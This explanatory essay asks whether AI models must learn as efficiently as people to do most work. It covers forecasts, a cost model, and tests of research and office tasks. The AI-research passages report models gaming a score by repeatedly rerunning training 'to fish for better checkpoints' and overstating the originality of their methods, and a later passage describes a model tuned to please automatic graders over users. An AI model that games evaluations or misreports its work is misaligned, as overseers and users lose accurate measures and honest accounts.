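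Byrnes has said that his view and Bouchard's are compatible, since both hold that current methods lack something important. The two disagree about how soon researchers will find it and how much computing it will then require, and neither can be inferred from the size of the gap between people and neural networks. Such research can take decades, but it can also be quick. For example, reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers became a central part of training at every leading company within about a year.

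The 2026 LessWrong post that tried to explain away the gap rejects the premise they share. Its author attributes most of the difference to unfair comparisons and thinks known methods can close much of the rest. Most of these methods use more computation per example. The author therefore expects training a human-level AI to take at least a thousand times the computing power of the best gaming card, but sees no reason to expect a delay of decades.

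Byrnes replied that the view of the brain as an enormous language model "hangs together" but is probably wrong. He points out that people keep learning throughout life, that they don't learn by directly imitating recorded behaviour as language models do, and that the circuits of the cortex look nothing like the layers of a transformer. These differences make it plausible that the brain uses a better algorithm, but they don't show that a machine needs that algorithm too.

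Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, told Patel in a November 2025 interview that models generalise dramatically worse than people. He compared them to a student who has practised competitive programming for 10,000 hours, and said that a student who did nearly as well after 100 hours would probably have the better career. Sutskever argued that simply making models bigger was no longer enough and that the field needed new research again. He still expected a system that learns like a person in five to 20 years.

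Patel's position has shifted. In June 2025, he argued that models were less useful than their scores suggested because they couldn't learn on the job, and he gave even odds that AI would learn on the job as easily as a person by 2032. By December, he described himself as moderately pessimistic about the next few years and extremely optimistic about the longer term. His 2026 essay, *The data black hole at the center of AI*, focuses more on training. Patel suspects that models have hardly become more sample-efficient in recent years and that companies have mainly given them more and better data.

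He also argues that data must be driving progress because models with public weights trail the best private ones by only about four months. Rivals can copy data by collecting a model's answers, he reasons, but can't copy training tricks this way. However, a rival that trains on a model's answers can pick up its abilities whether they came from better data or a better algorithm. Companies also learn about each other's methods from published papers and from staff who change jobs.

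### How the predictions have turned out

Most forecasters have expected too little of AI. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Benjamin Todd checked 18 months of predictions. The public and superforecasters (people chosen for their record of accurately predicting world events) were furthest off. AI experts came closer but were also too cautious, and the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd was more optimistic than most, but he expected models to score only 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. They reached 94% in September.

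These errors show that forecasters are bad at predicting capabilities, but many of them may not have been thinking about sample efficiency. To judge the track record of the argument from slow learning, we need predictions based on it.

In a November 2025 post, Bouchard asked why language models had not produced a single correct and novel idea in any scientific or academic field, and doubted that even a million times more data and computing would change this. The claim that they had produced none was already doubtful, because DeepMind's FunSearch had used a language model in 2023 to find new solutions to an open mathematical problem. Within a year of the post, AI models had produced major new results in mathematics. Bouchard's forecast for 2032 can't be judged yet, but one of the main claims supporting it no longer holds.

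Cotra remarked in 2021 that models always take longer than people to learn a task, but that is no longer true either. EfficientZero V2 is an exception on many Atari games, though it replayed its experience many times. GPT-6 Astra is another on ARC-AGI-3, though it had a huge amount of earlier training.

Progress in robotics has been closer to what the pessimists expected. *The data black hole at the center of AI* notes that a person can learn to operate an unfamiliar robot arm by remote control within hours, while millions of hours of recorded demonstrations haven't been enough for AI to do complex, open-ended physical work. Bouchard's complaint that AlphaStar can't learn from its opponents still applies to most models after training. Some optimists were also wrong about data. In 2022, another reader of *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* expected researchers to soon find easy ways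 to reduce the amount of data models need, and would have been surprised if the shortage still felt as pressing in 2025.

Predictions of weak AI have failed in fields where a company can produce practice material cheaply and check the answers automatically. They have held where experience comes from the physical world, or where the model has to keep what it learns. This suggests that the people who made these predictions were often right that machines learn slowly, but wrong to assume there wouldn't be enough data to make up for it.

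For the same reason, rising scores are only weak evidence about generalisation. If a model goes from 32% to 94% on a test, it may have become better at handling unfamiliar problems, or its developers may have trained it on many more problems of that kind. New proofs are better evidence, since nobody could have put them in the training data, but a model may still need far more practice than a mathematician to find them. These results can refute the claim that a slow learner will never do a certain thing, but they can't show how much it would manage with less practice.

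A prediction that limits the data would be a better test. Byrnes's challenge about driving comes close, because it limits both the earlier experience and the practice. The LessWrong post gives a 60% chance that a much larger version of EfficientZero V2, with a few known improvements, could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years (17,500 hours) of varied driving. That is hundreds of times more than a teenager's lessons but far less than the driving used to develop Waymo's or Tesla's systems. The larger model would also need more than a thousand times as much memory as the computer in a current Tesla has.

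## Do machines need to learn as fast as people to do most work?

A machine that learns slowly can still do a job, often more cheaply than people, if the cost of training is spread across many copies. Slow learning matters more when a task is rare, keeps changing, or requires examples that are expensive to collect. In 2026, AI models did best at problems whose answers a computer could check. Their failures at open-ended work look more like poor judgement and a lack of persistence than an inability to learn from few examples, although these causes are hard to separate.

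### One training for many workers

Patel argues in *The data black hole at the center of AI* that training a model can be extremely inefficient and still pay off, because the company spreads the cost over billions of sessions. In Patel's example, a person who had to read all the public code on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work, before she could write software would never have a career. She would spend years reading and could then work on only one project at a time. A company can use whole data centres to do the reading, then run many copies of the trained model at once.

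Training a model in advance works best for common tasks. Patel describes AI companies as betting that programmers, analysts and accountants spend much of their time on tasks that many others also do. He takes the companies' growing revenue as a sign that training models on these tasks is worth a great deal, even if models never learn as efficiently as people.

### A cost model with invented numbers

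Suppose, with imaginary numbers, that ten people each do a task 2,000 times a year, and that each task takes an hour of work, which costs $50. A person learns the task from 100 examples that cost $50 each, so training one person costs $5,000. A machine needs 100 times as many examples, so training it costs $500,000, but it then does each task for $5. The task stays the same for five years, during which the ten people would do it 100,000 times in total.

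The cost per task is then

machine: kEc/n + r

people: NEc/n + w

where E is the number of examples a person needs, c is the cost of each, and k is how many times more the machine needs. N is the number of people who do the task, and n is how often they do it before it changes. After training, each task costs r for the machine and w for a person. The machine is cheaper if

(k − N)Ec < (w − r)n

Here the left side is $450,000 and the right side is $4.5 million. The machine becomes cheaper after 10,000 tasks, which would take the ten people six months. Over the five years, it would stay cheaper even if it needed up to 910 times as many examples as a person. If more than 100 people did the task, training the machine would cost less than training them.

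The table changes one assumption at a time, except in the last row.

| Case | Machine, per task | People, per task |
|---|---|---|
| As described | $10 | $50.50 |
| Rare: one person does it 200 times a year | $505 | $55 |
| Changing: everyone has to relearn it each month | $305 | $80 |
| Costly data: each example costs $5,000 | $505 | $100 |
| Costly data, but 10,000 people do the task | $5.50 | $100 |

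The last row shows that a big enough market can pay for expensive examples. Money helps less when the task changes often. Ten people do only about 1,700 tasks a month, so they would need six months to produce 10,000 examples of a new version, and by then the task would have changed six times. Ten thousand people would produce that many examples in a few hours.

The model assumes that the machine does the task as well as a person and that its mistakes cost nothing extra, which favours the machine. It also treats every skill as separate, which favours people. If learning to review leases makes the machine better at reviewing loan agreements, it needs fewer than 10,000 new examples to learn the second skill.

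### What companies buy

AI companies buy examples skill by skill. Patel points to job listings from Mercor and Surge, two firms that recruit experts to help train models. The listings are for specialists to turn old documents into polished Word files, lawyers to write realistic securities filings, and consultants to write market research. The experts also explain their reasoning and write rubrics, or lists of criteria for grading an answer. Patel says the suppliers earn billions of dollars a year and will soon earn tens of billions. He estimates that each skill takes at least hundreds of experts, but gives no source for this.

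A public test of AI models gives a better idea of what one example can cost. The Decoder's *500 investment bankers review AI outputs and find none ready* describes BankerToolBench, a set of 100 tasks that junior bankers do, such as building a financial model in a spreadsheet. A banker needs about five hours to do one task, but 172 current and former bankers spent more than 5,700 hours writing the set, or 57 hours per task. At $100 an hour (another invented figure), each task would cost $5,700 to write, slightly more than in the "costly data" rows above. Companies may spend less on a training task than researchers spend on a public test.

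A model can practice one such task many times. The bankers' rubrics average about 150 criteria, and an AI grader that applies them agrees with human reviewers 88.2% of the time, slightly more often than two human reviewers agree with each other. With a grader like this, a company can build a practice environment, a simulated workplace in which a model tries a task and gets a score. Patel notes that in a common training method, the model attempts each task hundreds or thousands of times, while a student might solve a textbook problem once or twice. The model therefore needs far more practice attempts than the number of tasks a company buys.

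Paying for tasks doesn't guarantee their quality. SemiAnalysis, an AI research firm, used 14 specialist suppliers for GDPx, its test of long office tasks. According to Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check*, SemiAnalysis's quality check found that nearly half of the tasks in a popular coding test were broken.

### Situations nobody trained for

Most jobs also include work for which nobody sells examples. Bouchard's *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling* mentions business deals negotiated in private and factory equipment that rarely appears in online videos. Bouchard also argues that having a skill includes being able to adapt when conditions change, which nearly every occupation requires. Patel partly agrees. He thinks some jobs, including software engineering, regularly involve problems very different from anything in the training data.

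Much of what an employee learns on the job is useful only in that workplace, such as which customer prefers a phone call or why last year's plan failed. This is the rare case in the cost model. Nobody will pay for 10,000 examples of one office's habits, so a machine has to learn them from about as few examples as a person does. Models can do this while the information is in their prompt, but getting them to retain it for months is still a problem.

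Unfamiliar equipment is less of an obstacle than Bouchard suggests, at least when a model can read how it works. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026), Ethan Mollick describes asking Claude Fable 5.2 to turn a tiny keyboard with a few light-up keys into a game console, a task that had no public instructions as far as he could tell. The model studied the keyboard's existing software to learn how its lights and knob worked, then wrote six games on the first try. A factory machine may not come with such a complete source of information.

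GPT-6 Astra's efficient play in the ARC-AGI-3 games also weakens the claim that models always need thousands of examples to learn anything new. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation says the model has become more efficient at learning to handle unfamiliar environments. But a game is much simpler than a workplace, and the player quickly sees whether an action helped.

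Mollick calls Fable 5.2 "almost" a general intelligence, which he defines as an AI as good as most experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer. He points out that this definition excludes most jobs, where using a computer is one task among many.

### Teaching robots

A robot can't learn physical work from text alone. People usually collect examples by operating the robot by remote control while a computer records the movements, so each hour of data takes an hour of a person's time and an hour on a robot. As Patel notes, even millions of hours of this data haven't been enough for open-ended work.

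At an assumed $50 an hour, a million hours would cost $50 million, which a large AI company can easily afford. Getting enough variety is probably harder. A thousand hours of folding towels in one laundry provide little information about another laundry's machines, and even less about washing dishes.

General-purpose models may reduce the need for demonstrations. Anthropic's announcement, quoted in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026), describes robots controlled by Fable 5.2 unscrewing a bottle cap, solving a puzzle cube and drawing a picture. The company says the model has become much better at controlling robots, even for tasks it was never explicitly trained for. Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% on RoboDojo, a test with a simulated two-armed robot, compared with 27.6% for its predecessor Fable 5.1 and 29.8% for GPT-6 Astra, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos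 models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. Fable 5.2 also did better than most systems built specifically for robots.

What a model learns from text, images and code can partly replace practice with a robot, just as what a teenager learned in childhood partly replaces driving lessons. The result doesn't yet show that such a model can do a physical job. The robot was simulated, so it couldn't wear out or drop a customer's plates, and the model still missed a third of the score.

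### When a computer can check the answer

When answers are easy to check, a company can train a slow learner without buying the answers, and the model can make many attempts and keep only those that pass. If a model solves a problem on 5% of its attempts, the chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.95^100, or 99.4%. Without a way to check, the user has to pick an attempt and will usually pick a wrong one.

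Mathematics is the clearest example. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that an unreleased OpenAI model solved or made progress on 372 mathematics problems. Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) says that the model received about 4,000 problems, mostly with one prompt each, so it made progress on about 9% of them. An employee with that record would soon lose her job, but in mathematics a company can ignore the failures and still gain new knowledge from the successes. The proofs don't show how well a model does on work that is harder to check.

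Being able to measure success isn't always enough, though. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which models had to invent a training method. The standard was SDPO, a recent human invention in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither GPT-5.6 Sol nor Claude Fable 5 had seen the SDPO paper. Each worked without internet access and had 3,000 GPU-hours (hours of computing on one AI chip) to beat a strong existing method.

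Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement on a generous count, but only 15% after the researchers adjusted for its slower method. It seems to have done this by copying older methods. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, which Fable 5 described in its notes as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). Both also presented their methods as more original than they were.

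The models' difficulty learning from few examples may explain part of this shortfall. Every experiment used some of the 3,000 hours, so the models couldn't make thousands of attempts as they can in mathematics, and a good researcher learns more from each failed experiment. But models that already had the idea also fell short, so much of the difficulty must lie in carrying it out and persisting when early results are poor. GPT-6 Astra, whose training data probably included the SDPO paper, rebuilt part of the method and got the highest score of any model, but still did worse than the original. Fable 5.1 tried to build SDPO and stopped after several bad results. Fable 5 didn't match the original even when given the paper.

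### Research without a score

Many research questions have no score to improve. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the main questions of two unpublished papers and asked researchers who had written those papers to review the results. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect data unlike what a model was trained on. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8. For each question, they had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, extra money for experiments, and full internet access.

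Both authors rejected the agents' papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering with almost no human help, including running hundreds of experiments and fixing crashing computers. Most of the collaborators the researchers surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on technical errors. The authors also found the agents' first ideas reasonable and similar to their own.

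The agents then abandoned these ideas too quickly. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other rejected six approaches within 14 hours, after tests on small or artificial data sets. It argued that no such detector could exist and did not change direction again, although it had more than 100 hours left. Both spent less than half of their $3,000. The agents' own reviews, which ran for up to 15 rounds, never recommended acceptance, but the agents responded mainly by adding caveats.

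Most of this looks like a problem of judgement and persistence. The reviews contained many of the authors' main objections, so the agents had the information but didn't act on it. More examples of the research topic wouldn't obviously have helped. Kirgis and colleagues suspect that agents misjudge what they can do in a given time, because they learned from people's writing but can revise a paper hundreds of times in a few hours.

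Poor judgement could result from slow learning. A doctoral student can develop a sense of what makes a good paper from a few projects and some harsh comments. If a model needs hundreds of times as many projects, and it takes months to find out whether each was worthwhile, nobody can supply enough of them. The agents' reviews also fit this explanation, because they listed the most serious flaws among many minor ones, as if the agents could recognise a flaw but perhaps not judge how much it mattered.

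Kirgis and colleagues also cite a clearer failure to learn from experience. In an experiment at Epoch AI, three leading models (Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) played a complex board game 30 times. They could write down what they had learned after each game, but they didn't improve. Most people would get better over 30 games. All three models are older than the ones that mastered ARC-AGI-3.

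The evidence on research is thin. It covers two papers, and the reviewers had their own preferred answers and knew that an AI had written the submissions. Several of the researchers are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself explosively, which they say could have influenced the design. They repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software. This agent found more realistic data and used its whole budget, but it spent the money in about two days, mostly on trying out ideas, which left little for testing the best one properly.

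### Office work

Epoch AI also tested newer models on its own work in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026). None of the six models met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65% when graded by people, although the two are nearly tied on Epoch AI's index of standard tests. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people, which makes it hard for them to correct themselves. But two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre.

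This fits a comment in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026) that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but often misjudges what the user wants. The essay adds that the model is very good at producing answers that an AI grader would rate highly. If so, training against automatic graders may have taught it to satisfy the grader instead of the user.

Tests of longer office projects give even lower scores, partly because they are strict.

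| Test | Work | Result |
|---|---|---|
| BankerToolBench (spring) | Junior bankers' tasks | No output ready for a client; 16% of GPT-5.4's were a useful starting point |
| AA-Briefcase (summer) | Projects that take people weeks | Claude Fable 5, the best model, met every criterion on 3% of tasks |
| GDPx (November) | Tasks of up to eight hours in 11 fields | The best model completed 12%; nearly all scored 0% in finance and law |

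In these tests, models have to find the relevant facts themselves. Under30CEO reports that one finance task in GDPx involves about 2,000 files. According to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*, stronger models meet the obvious requirements of AA-Briefcase but miss details that require combining several sources. They seem to miss them mainly because they don't search thoroughly enough. An employee with a year at the company would know where to look, so part of the difficulty also comes from starting every task as a newcomer. The tests don't measure how large that part is.

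Higher scores on other tests can overstate what AI can do. In *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed three earlier tests of paid digital work and found that the tasks were well defined and fairly self-contained. They conclude that even high scores wouldn't show that AI could take over a whole profession.

### The part that remains

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between how well AI does on checkable tasks and on open-ended ones. The results in mathematics and research support this, though the tests of research mostly used models from before the autumn. The boundary can also move, because a good rubric makes part of an open-ended task checkable. Such rubrics are much of what AI companies buy from experts.

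How much the remaining part matters depends on how much of the work it makes up. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026) applies Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. If AI does a share p of the work s times faster and the rest takes as long as before, the whole job speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If AI does half of a 100-hour project 100 times faster than people, the project still takes 50.5 hours, so it is only about twice as fast. If AI does 90% of the work at that speed, the project takes 10.9 hours and is about nine times as fast. People would spend ten of those hours on the tasks that the machine hasn't learned.
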